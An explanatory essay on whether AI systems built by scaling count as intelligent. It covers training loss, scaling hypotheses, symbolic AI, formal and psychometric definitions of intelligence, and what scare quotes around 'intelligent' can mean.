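# What counts as intelligence in AI systems made by scaling

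## What does it mean to make an AI system by scaling?

Scaling an AI system means improving it by making it larger and training it with more data and computing power, with few changes to its design. The most capable systems of the 2020s, including OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, were made largely this way. Nobody wrote components for reasoning or planning into them. The people who build and study these systems disagree about whether to call them intelligent, and much of the disagreement comes from how they are made.

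In August 2023, in *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, why throwing "big blobs of compute at a wide enough distribution of data" makes a system intelligent. (Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system.) Amodei answered that "we still don't know" and that it was almost entirely an empirical fact. He offered a possible explanation but acknowledged that it was not rigorous. Patel also assumed that the resulting system is intelligent, and Amodei did not dispute this.

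### One sentence through a network

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable values called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that made a strong case for scaling, had 175 billion weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that training adjusts the weights automatically, in small steps, to lower a number called the loss, which measures how badly the network does at some task.

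A language model is trained to predict what comes next in a text. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each word in "To be or not to be" is one token. During training, the network receives "To be or not to" and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Nearly all language models use a type of network called the transformer, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Layer after layer, it updates these lists with information from the other tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones. This operation, called attention, lets the list for the last "to" take on the information that "be or not" came before it.

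The loss on this single prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. An untrained network with a vocabulary of, say, 50,000 tokens gives "be" about one chance in 50,000, and its loss is 10.8. A network that has met the line many times might give it a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.1. An algorithm works out which way each weight would have to move to make the loss slightly smaller, moves it a tiny step, and goes on to the next piece of text. Over *N* tokens the loss is the average

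L = −(1/N) Σ ln P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

Laboratories often instead report perplexity, which is *e* to the power L. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. To write text, a trained model picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs again on the longer text.

Pretraining repeats this procedure over trillions of words from websites, books, articles and computer code. It produces a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions badly.

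Amodei told Patel that researchers can sometimes forecast loss to several significant figures, but that they find it very hard to predict when a model will gain a specific ability, such as doing arithmetic or writing code. With addition, he said, the probability of the right answer may climb from one in a million to one in a thousand long before the model gets a sum right. Under the formula, that increase halves the loss on that token, from 13.8 to 6.9.

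The measure is still in use at the frontier. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that developers adopt the measure as a common one. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss across the 13 models in the series fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, some seven times faster. OpenAI measured loss on code from its own codebase that it had held back from training, so the figures may not carry over to other kinds of text.

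### Rewards, and learning from the prompt

Before people talk to a base model, developers train it further on examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training strengthens whatever led to a high reward. The reward may come from people who rank answers, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a mathematical answer is correct. Pretraining loss does not measure what the model learns in this second stage of training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage is when models learn to solve science problems and behave as assistants, among other things.

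Training with rewards takes more design work than training on text. In text, the next token is always there to check a prediction against. Amodei told Patel that with rewards, somebody has to design how the scoring works, and that he expected this to slow things down a bit. Any such slowdown is hard to find in the record. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration to April 2024, after which the best score on its combined index of benchmarks grew almost twice as fast as before. That was roughly when the leading laboratories turned to reinforcement learning and to "reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer. The timing is weak evidence that this change caused the acceleration, though it fits what the laboratories report about their own methods.

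Scaled systems can also adapt without any change to their weights, through in-context learning, which means picking up a new task from material in the prompt. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the independent writer Gwern Branwen thought this was the most important thing about GPT-3. Given a few examples, the model could translate, unscramble anagrams or do some arithmetic, although its designers had built in nothing for learning from examples. Amodei recalls seeing an early form of this around the time of GPT-2. When someone typed in a list of house prices and floor areas, the model would continue the pattern, in effect fitting a straight line to the data. He says it did this "not great", but the exact problem was new to it.

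### The Big Blob of Compute

In February 2026 Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, put his old question to Amodei again, in a harder form. For pretraining, the public had seen loss fall steadily across many orders of magnitude of compute. For reinforcement learning it had seen no comparable law. So what was the scaling hypothesis now? Amodei replied that he held the same view as in 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Clever new techniques matter little, on this view, and only about seven things matter much:

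1. how much raw compute there is;
2. how much data;
3. how good the data are, and how broad;
4. how long the training lasts;
5. whether the objective can go on scaling, as predicting the next token can, or reaching a goal for a reward.

The sixth and seventh, normalisation and conditioning, keep the numbers inside the network in a workable range.

Breadth of data is on the list because of something Amodei saw first-hand. GPT-1 learned from a fairly small and narrow body of literary text, and getting better at predicting that text did not help it much with other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a wide sample of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and only then did the skill begin to generalise, or hold up on cases unlike those in training. He expects the same to happen with reinforcement learning as it moves from mathematics contests to code and many other tasks. His evidence so far is that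 contest scores rise log-linearly with training, so that multiplying the training time by a given factor adds about the same number of points each time, and that Anthropic sees this on a wide variety of tasks. This shows that more training on a kind of task keeps improving performance on it. It is weaker evidence of generalisation than the pretraining result, where training on prediction alone improved performance on tasks the model was not being trained to do.

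Gwern gives a figure for GPT-3 that comes to about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations for training. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) and a commenter there report that, according to Anthropic, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used no more than about 10²⁶, including reinforcement learning. That is at most about three hundred times as much as GPT-3.

Amodei regards his hypothesis as basically the same as the one in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton (2019). Sutton saw one pattern recur over seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off and a general method that can use more computation overtakes it. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how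 people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models outdid programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. The lesson is bitter because people found the losing approach more illuminating. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in methods for discovering things rather than what they have already discovered.

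The two claims are related but not quite the same. Sutton names both search and learning as methods that scale, and he says learning played little part in the 1997 chess program. He also does not suggest learning from human text, and he has since become a critic of language models.

### When the builder could point to the part that reasons

The approach that Sutton argued against was based on a theory of intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, gave the theory its best-known form in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975). They defined a physical symbol system as one that contains symbols, which are physical patterns; expressions, which are structures of symbols; and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression can stand for an object in the world or for a process that the system can carry out.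 They hypothesized that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

They also gave an account of how it solves problems. Stating a problem means giving a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates. In chess, checkmate is easy to recognise, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves. A chess program therefore generates possible moves and uses rules of thumb, called heuristics, to decide which are worth pursuing. An early program of theirs, the General Problem Solver, kept this machinery separate from the knowledge of any particular task, and many of its mechanisms came from records of people thinking aloud while working on problems. They told their audience that "neither machines nor programs are black boxes", since people had designed them and could open them up and look inside.

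MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised physicians on treating bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) describes its two main parts, a knowledge base and an inference engine. The knowledge base held rules that specialists in infectious disease had helped to write, of the form "if there is evidence that A and B are true, conclude there is evidence that C is true". The inference engine applied these rules, mostly by working backwards from a possible conclusion. To find out about C, it looked for a rule that concludes C. If that rule required B, it looked for a rule that concludes B, and if that rule required A, it prompted the physician for information about A. The specialists could follow such a chain and object to a particular step. If someone asked where the reasoning happened, the builders could point to the inference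 engine. People could still disagree about whether chaining rules together counts as reasoning, but they would have known exactly what process they were disagreeing about.

### What people still design

People still design scaled systems. They chose the transformer, and Amodei concedes that the returns to scale would have been different with an older type of network. They also decide which text the model is trained on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of making a frontier model into research and engineering, and the engineering alone includes writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training run. People also supply tools, such as a web browser, and build practice environments in which a model earns rewards for using them.

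These environments are the most awkward case for the idea that abilities come from scale alone. Patel pressed Amodei on companies that build them for particular pieces of office software. If a developer builds an environment for practising spreadsheet tasks and the model then handles spreadsheets, the skill most likely came from that practice. Amodei answered that the goal is to collect enough varied practice for the model to generalise, and that developers aren't trying to cover every skill, just as they weren't in pretraining. That is probably an accurate description of the aim, but one would have to test each skill to see how far it extends beyond the environments where the model practised it.

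Even so, the balance has shifted a long way since MYCIN. Pachocki writes that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training one predictor on a very large body of data, though from a distance modern AI may look like older software, with a different technique for each capability. He doesn't put the word "intelligence" in quotation marks or argue for using it.

The AI systems this process produces in late 2026 are very capable. The testing organisation METR found that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could work for at least 16 hours on its long-task benchmark, close to the most the benchmark could measure. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors.

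People who make an AI system by scaling specify a goal and a procedure, but not the abilities that result. For example, GPT-2 and GPT-3 had much the same architecture and the same objective, but GPT-3 was 117 times larger. According to Gwern, GPT-2 could manage familiar tasks such as summarising a text, while GPT-3 could take on new ones from a few examples. Nobody could have inferred this difference from the two designs, which were nearly the same.

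The objective used to train a system does not fully describe what the system does. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a system trained to predict tokens only predicts tokens, and so cannot reason. That argument also ignores the later training. Similarly, a system does not necessarily reason just because it was rewarded for correct proofs. People could learn from MYCIN's design what they were being asked to call intelligent, but the design of a scaled system shows them only how it was produced, not what it is or what it would need to count as intelligent.

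## What do the main definitions of intelligence require?

Whether a scaled system counts as intelligent depends partly on the definition. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some 70 definitions, with 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and expert bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Some are very short. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as "what is measured by intelligence tests". Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, called it "the ability to solve hard problems", and the psychologist Herbert Woodrow called it "the capacity to acquire capacity".

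Legg and Hutter thought that many of these definitions had the same meaning in different words. Three features recurred: an agent interacts with an environment, succeeds at some goal, and can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these into their own definition of intelligence, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They didn't make learning and understanding separate requirements because they thought an agent needs both of them to succeed in a wide range of environments.

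The main definitions of intelligence conflict in some cases. A system that solves very hard problems but cannot learn anything new is intelligent by Minsky's definition but not by Woodrow's. People disagree about scaled systems in much the same way. Some require a system to achieve goals, some to learn efficiently, some to match the range of human abilities, and some to have the right internal workings. Others decline to define intelligence and reason from clear cases instead.

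### Achieving goals

Later the same year, in *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) turned their sentence into a formula. In their setup, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up, keeping the coins after a right guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice after a few rounds and change the guess.

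The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent. Mathematically it is only a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment, a similar rule for observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
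- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it, which rewards agents that prefer simple explanations. They point out that intelligence tests also reward this preference. A test-taker asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 gets credit for answering 10 but not 58, even though a fourth-degree polynomial fits all four numbers and continues with 58.

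IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score, because it earns a high reward in only one environment, and chess takes a fairly long program to describe. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward would score higher. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs up every computable environment before each action and that no computer can run. Nobody can work out the exact score of a person or a language model, because no computer can calculate K.

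An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, which is very little for something like a real workplace, has a weight of about 10^(−301). Most of the score therefore comes from very simple environments, and it isn't clear how well a model trained on human text would do in them. Legg and Hutter have the same doubt about people. They suggest that people may not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in processing input from the human senses.

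### Who decides which environments are simple?

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, whose shortest descriptions take 2, 4 and 6 bits. Their weights are 0.25, 0.0625 and about 0.016. A specialist earns a reward of 1 in A and nothing in the other two. A generalist earns 0.6 in all three.

Specialist: 0.25 × 1 = 0.25

Generalist: (0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.016) × 0.6 ≈ 0.20

The specialist comes out ahead, although it fails in two environments out of three, because A has more weight than B and C together.

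However, the length of a description depends on the language. A programming language with a built-in command for chess can describe chess very briefly. Suppose that a different reference machine reverses the lengths, so that A takes 6 bits and C takes 2. Although neither agent has changed, the specialist's score falls to about 0.016, while the generalist's stays at 0.20, more than twelve times as high.

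Any reference machine can imitate any other by running a translation program of fixed length, so changing the machine can change K by at most a constant. That constant hardly matters for the complexity of a very long string. But in the intelligence formula it is in the exponent, and in this example a difference of four bits divided the specialist's score by 16.

Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that a different machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be if the choice of machine is unrestricted. They describe an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and the other brings none. They prove that a legitimate weighting can give this environment 99.9% of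 the weight. An agent that makes the wrong first move then scores less than 0.001, however capable it is otherwise.

AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible on its own reference machine, but it can score close to zero on another. Any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, scores almost the maximum on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

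An obvious fix would be to allow only "natural" reference machines, but nobody has found a good way to identify them. One proposal was to rank machines by how easily they simulate each other, but no stable ranking of this kind exists. Another is to require a short program that translates between the chosen machine and a standard one, but somebody still has to choose the standard.

Leike and Hutter's proofs show that anyone who uses the measure to call one system more intelligent than another relies on a separate judgement about which environments are simple. But Leike and Hutter designed their machines to make the measure fail, and they call the machines unnatural. The proofs therefore don't show that switching between two ordinary programming languages would change how GPT-3 and a chess program rank.

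### Learning efficiently

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since some definitions favor the child, who learns quickly, and others favor the adult, who can do more. They argue that solving a difficult problem at once is mostly a matter of experience, and that solving it eventually may take little intelligence, since trying a vast number of solutions might work. This leaves learning as fast as the problem allows as the sign of intelligence. Their formula takes some account of learning speed, because an agent that learns slowly can miss rewards.

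Legg and Hutter's definition takes no account of computing power. Several of the definitions they collected do. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's, for example, requires the best use of "limited resources – including time". Legg and Hutter reply that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent because its brain was smaller.

Other writers, including the AI researcher François Chollet and the scientists David and John Krakauer, define intelligence mainly by efficiency. How efficient a scaled system is then depends largely on what counts as the learner. In the universal intelligence formula, the agent is the finished model. The trillions of words of pretraining are part of how it was made, and only what it picks up during the test, for example through in-context learning, counts as learning. If the learner is instead the whole training process,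 those words are its experience, and it has needed an enormous amount.

### Matching the human range

A more practical approach starts with human abilities. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that at least matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on test scores. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues made their list of ten from those that remained after dropping six physical or sensory ones.

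Each of the ten is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit won't solve | 0 | 7 |
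| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what it has recently learned | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
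| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each area's ten points are divided among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth four points, deduction and working out what other people believe are worth two each, and planning and adaptation are worth one each. GPT-5 lost two points on induction and the one for adaptation, which includes a card-sorting game whose rule the player must infer from feedback. Graders have no fixed set of questions. They use the best tests they can find and judge whether the system can do the task, so two graders may reach different totals.

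No later official scores seem to exist. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used their published scores in November. The zero for memory storage is therefore a finding about GPT-5 in 2025 and may not hold for the much stronger systems of late 2026.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing a system's whole profile of scores, because a system with a total of 90 could still be crippled by a kind of amnesia. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights turn intelligence into a flat checklist, on which 90% for speed adds nine points even if the system can't retain anything from one session to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to taking a plain average of the ten scores. A geometric mean, which multiplies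 the scores together before taking a root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because of its memory score.

The choice of abilities matters just as much. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives half of its score for generality to sensing and movement. A system with no body and full marks in every cognitive domain would score 0.5 out of 1, but it could score 100% under the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, which leaves out motor skills and touch. Someone has to choose the weights, just as someone has to choose the reference machine, but everyone can see what the weights are.

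Fixing the list in advance means that a system cannot pass by excelling at a favourable selection of tasks, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out. But covering ten domains is different from coping with conditions unlike those in training, which the definition doesn't separately require.

An older worry about giving machines tests designed for people is that these tests assume the taker can do more than answer test questions. Legg and Hutter noted in 2007 that this is safe to assume of a human but not of a computer, and that a program could get a respectable IQ score while being nearly useless at anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues try to guard against this by having graders rephrase questions and treat success on any one dataset as insufficient. They also warn about "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness.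 For example, a model with no lasting memory may keep a whole codebase in its prompt, or a model may look up facts that it can't reliably recall. A good result alone may therefore not show whether the system has the underlying ability they want to measure.

### Clear cases and no exact boundary

A score of 100 means mastery in all ten areas. Many people with a degree would not reach it, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. This is one reason to start instead from the cases everyone agrees on.

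Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue in a February 2026 commentary in *Nature* that current language models are generally intelligent. In extracts published in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, they write that "we recognize paradigm cases without needing exact boundaries". Humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not, although it calculates better than any human, and any exact threshold between them would be arbitrary. They argue that we infer other people's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and that we should treat AI systems the same way. They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we have for the models. They don't count slow learning against the models, since a chess master who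 took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

One argument that LLMs already have human-level intelligence begins with a common informal definition: a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. When critics reply that some of those tasks involve a body, its proponents call this a human-centred bias, because people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio. The philosopher Daniel Story, commenting on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, finds this use of the word "intelligence" "shifty", and points out that such an alien would not meet the original definition. In a passage that a commenter quotes on the same post, the proponents explain that they are not laying down a definition but using cases "from Einstein to aliens to oracles" to refine the concept. That makes the position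 consistent, but the verdict then depends on which cases one finds convincing.

The same commenter gives a harder example, in which aliens arrive whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock. This is a form of play, but it involves no strategy or choices. The word "game" has always worked well enough without a definition, but clear cases such as chess and football don't settle whether it applies here. Scaled systems may raise the same problem for the word "intelligence". In people, the abilities on Hendrycks and colleagues' list usually occur together, so we have never had to decide which of them the word depends on. But GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for remembering things from the day before. Reynolds suggests treating general intelligence as a cluster of properties, with no exact boundary, and asking whether the properties support one another.

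### Working in the right way inside

Another philosopher, Tim Maudlin, accepts that we start from clear cases but thinks that Chen and his colleagues leave out relevant evidence. In a comment on Daily Nous, he writes that a quick look is enough to identify fruit in a grocery store, but would not be if you knew that a lot of people had been making convincing imitations. In the same way, behaviour is good evidence of intelligence in a human because we know that a human brain produced it, and we assume that brain works roughly as ours does. We know that a language model came about very differently. For Maudlin, intelligence means producing the behaviour in an appropriately similar way, so a system's history affects how strongly its behaviour counts as evidence of intelligence.

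Some definitions of intelligence require a particular kind of inner process. The philosopher Ned Block proposed one in 1981, and Legg and Hutter cite the AI researcher Ricardo Gudwin, who wanted to examine a system's architecture and algorithms as well as its behaviour. Newell and Simon's definition of general intelligent action, which is in Legg and Hutter's collection, requires only behaviour that suits a system's ends and its environment. They separately hypothesised that such behaviour requires a physical symbol system. If a scaled system without one behaved intelligently, their hypothesis would be wrong, but the system would still meet their definition.

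A recent definition combines behaviour with properties that are harder to observe. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) require motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causality, and learning from experience. They say a model that only predicts text lacks motivation, because nothing in prediction alone makes one outcome better than another. They think a language model working as an agent on the internet could meet all four requirements. Their imagined agent stores its memories in files, which they count as learning from experience because such learning can mean changing something outside the system as well as inside it. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the files a contortion, so the two groups could disagree about whether an agent can learn even after watching it do the same work.

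The table sets out what each approach asks about a scaled system, and which further facts could change the answer.

| What the approach requires | Question about a scaled system | Can training history change the verdict? | Can inner workings? | Can learning speed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving goals | How much reward would it earn across all computable environments? | No | No | Yes, but only for learning during the test |
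| Learning efficiently | How much skill does it gain from a given amount of experience? | Yes, if training counts as experience | Not directly | Yes |
| Matching the human range | Does it have all the broad abilities of a well-educated adult? | Not in itself, but practice on the test questions makes the scores unreliable | Partly, because a workaround may not count as the ability | Only where a test measures it |
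| Resembling clear cases, as Chen and colleagues judge them | Does its behaviour put it with people or with pocket calculators? | No | No | No |
| Working in the right way inside | Does the right kind of process produce its behaviour? | Yes, as evidence about the process | Yes | Only if the process has to include learning |

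## What do quotation marks around "intelligent" say?

Writers who don't want to commit to any of these definitions can put the word in quotation marks. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) do this in the title of *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* and throughout the paper. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they surveyed researchers in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields. Of the 303 who finished the survey, 29% agreed that current systems built on language models were intelligent.

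The inner quotation marks make the sentence "After enough training, the system becomes 'intelligent'" look more cautious. A writer could still mean at least five different things by it, and a finding that refutes one of them may not bear on the others.

### Using a word and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) gives the example of "Jim went to Paris", which uses the name to talk about a person, and "'Jim' has three letters", which mentions the name to talk about the name itself. Similarly, "The system is intelligent" is about a system, and "'Intelligent' has eleven letters" is about a word. Replacing "intelligent" with "clever" leaves the meaning of the first sentence roughly the same but makes the second false.

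A writer can also do both at once. If a journalist reports that Alice said life "is difficult to understand", we learn both what Alice thinks about life and which words she chose. Philosophers call this mixed quotation, and the report would seem false if Alice had never used those words. *On an alleged distinction between Mixed Quotation and Scare Quoting* compares it with the scare quotes in "Several 'groupies' followed the band on their tour", a sentence whose truth doesn't seem to depend in the same way on anyone having said "groupies". Most philosophers agree that the marks in mixed quotation affect whether a sentence is true, but there is no such agreement about scare quotes.

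Predelli (2003), in *Scare Quotes and Their Relation to Other Semantic Issues*, connects scare quotes with two other ways of conveying more than a sentence's plain content. The first is conventional implicature. "She is rich but honest" suggests a contrast between wealth and honesty, yet someone who sees no contrast would hesitate to call the sentence false. The second is metalinguistic negation, in which a speaker objects to the wording rather than the facts, as in "We didn't 'grab a bite', we dined." Someone who insists that a system isn't "intelligent", just very well trained, may likewise agree with an opponent about everything the system can do.

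In the more detailed account McCullagh (2017) gives in *Scare-Quoting and Incorporation*, the writer flags some words for the reader to interpret as if another speaker had used them. The reader works out who that speaker is, or at least what kind of person, and gives the words the meaning that person gives them. For example, the columnist Paul Krugman wrote that right-wing think tanks were still cranking out "studies" purporting to show that health reform had failed. A reader takes "studies" as someone at a think tank would, and so knows which documents Krugman means. The reader has to make a further inference to conclude that Krugman himself wouldn't call them studies.

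On this account, the marks don't themselves mean "not really". Noam Chomsky wrote that the slave labour camps of the new "empire of liberty" were a primary source of American wealth, and readers can tell that he rejects the phrase. McCullagh keeps the marks but replaces the slave labour camps with lush fields and forests, and now the writer may only be acknowledging that the phrase came from someone else. In *Scare quotes as deontic modals*, Wiślicki (2023) also argues that negation can hardly explain the ironic side of scare quotes, and instead compares them to deontic language, which deals with what people may or must do.

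McCullagh's account also explains how scare quotes can fail. When the *New York Times* reported that President Obama "bro yanked" his press secretary's head, readers could tell that the phrase came from somewhere else. But "intelligent" is a word everyone uses, so a reader of the sentence about training can't tell whether to interpret the word as an AI company's marketing department, a benchmark designer, or a philosopher of mind would.

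### Five things the writer might mean

| Reading of "intelligent" | What the writer is committed to | What would refute it | What would justify removing the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Denial:** it only seems so | The system lacks something that intelligence requires | Finding that it has the missing thing, or that intelligence doesn't require it | The same finding, if nothing else is missing |
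| **Suspended judgement:** it may or may not be | The evidence so far doesn't settle the question | Existing evidence that does settle it | Evidence that settles it in the system's favour |
| **Reported speech:** others call it that | Some group of people would use the word for this system | Finding that they wouldn't | Good reasons to agree with them |
| **Technical sense:** it scores well on set tasks | The system gets certain scores on tasks that the writer can name | Low scores, or high ones that came from leaked answers | A stated definition, or evidence that the scores go with intelligence in the everyday sense |
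| **Functional likeness:** it has states that work somewhat like ours | Treating the system as if it had beliefs, plans and so on explains what it does | Finding that this stops working when conditions change | An argument that working this way is enough, or evidence of whatever else it takes |

Many readers will take quotation marks around "intelligent" to mean that the writer doesn't think the system is intelligent. McCullagh, discussing Krugman's use of quotation marks around "studies", says it is hard to see why anyone would put them around such an ordinary word except to reject it, and "intelligent" is just as ordinary. A writer who does mean this should be able to say what the system is missing. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) says that current language models lack many of the features that intelligence requires, and he lists 18 things an AI system should be able to do. They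 include making plans for itself to carry out, acting without a prompt, remembering what people have told it, and caring about truth.

Because the list is specific, new systems can make it out of date. In January 2026 Rapaport saw no evidence that language models could make plans of their own. Systems that complete the long tasks in METR's benchmark have to plan and check whether the plan is working. Anyone who replies that these are only "plans" has to explain those quotation marks too. Rapaport expected something like this, since he remarks that the models' abilities advance almost daily, and he offers the list as a set of research goals.

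Other denials come without a list. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) describes a "just an X" fallacy, which is much the same mistake as Millière and Buckner's redescription fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, they point out, but it doesn't follow that he is *just* a basketball player. A sceptic might add that token prediction fully explains everything the system does. If "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has conceded that the system understands them. If it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed, without argument, that the system lacks this understanding.

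Cappelen and Dever also warn against treating poor performance as proof that a capacity is absent. They imagine aliens with perfect recall who decide that humans have no minds because we can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago. Neither argument shows that a language model is intelligent, but together they show that we can't justify the quotation marks just by describing the model's mechanism or listing its mistakes.

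AI researcher Murray Shanahan's essay *Talking about Large Language Models* is more careful than the "just an X" argument. Shanahan urges people to keep reminding themselves how these systems work. According to Rapaport, Shanahan separates the language model, a mathematical model of how tokens are distributed in human text, from the larger system that contains it, such as ChatGPT. Someone could deny that the model is intelligent and leave the question open for the larger system. A reader of "The system becomes 'intelligent'" can't tell which of the two the writer means.

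Shanahan also recommends describing what a language model does as predicting the next word. Rapaport compares this to answering "firing neurons" when someone asks what he is doing. That answer is true, but he is also writing an essay. Deciding whether a system that predicts words is also reasoning requires separate evidence.

A writer who uses the quotation marks to suspend judgement can't then recommend trusting a system's advice because it is "intelligent", or dismiss a risk because the system is only "intelligent". Surveys can miss people who suspend judgement. Højer and colleagues asked people whether they agreed or disagreed that current systems were intelligent, but gave them no way to answer that they were unsure. The 71% who didn't agree may therefore include many who would have preferred not to judge. Another 86 people started the survey but didn't finish it, and many left just before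 the questions about intelligence. Højer and colleagues suggest that even researchers interested in the subject may find it hard to specify what they mean by the word. That is plausible, though people abandon online surveys for many reasons.

A writer who uses the quotation marks to report other people's speech takes the least risk, because the claim is about those people and hardly any discovery about the system could prove it wrong. On McCullagh's account, they need not even have said "intelligent", as long as the word, as they use it, would apply to the system. Højer and colleagues are in roughly this position with the name of their own field. They write "AI" because everyone does, but add a footnote saying that the name implies the systems are intelligent, which most of their respondents didn't accept.

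The technical sense is common in research papers. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, explain that "intelligence" in machine learning typically refers to performance on specific benchmarks or tasks. Other mental words have more exact technical definitions. They describe one account on which a model introspects if it correctly reports a fact that a stronger model can't work out, even with access to everything the first model learned from. Anyone who uses a definition like this makes claims that can clearly turn out to be false. But once a writer has stated the definition, the quotation marks are unnecessary. Physicists write "work" without them, even though in their technical sense a person holding a heavy box motionless does no work on it.

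The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of redefinition explication. The new concept should be exact, fruitful, simple and similar to the old one. P. F. Strawson objected that explication only changes the subject. A benchmark score is exact, but people who put "intelligent" in quotation marks for this reason usually doubt that it is similar enough to the old concept.

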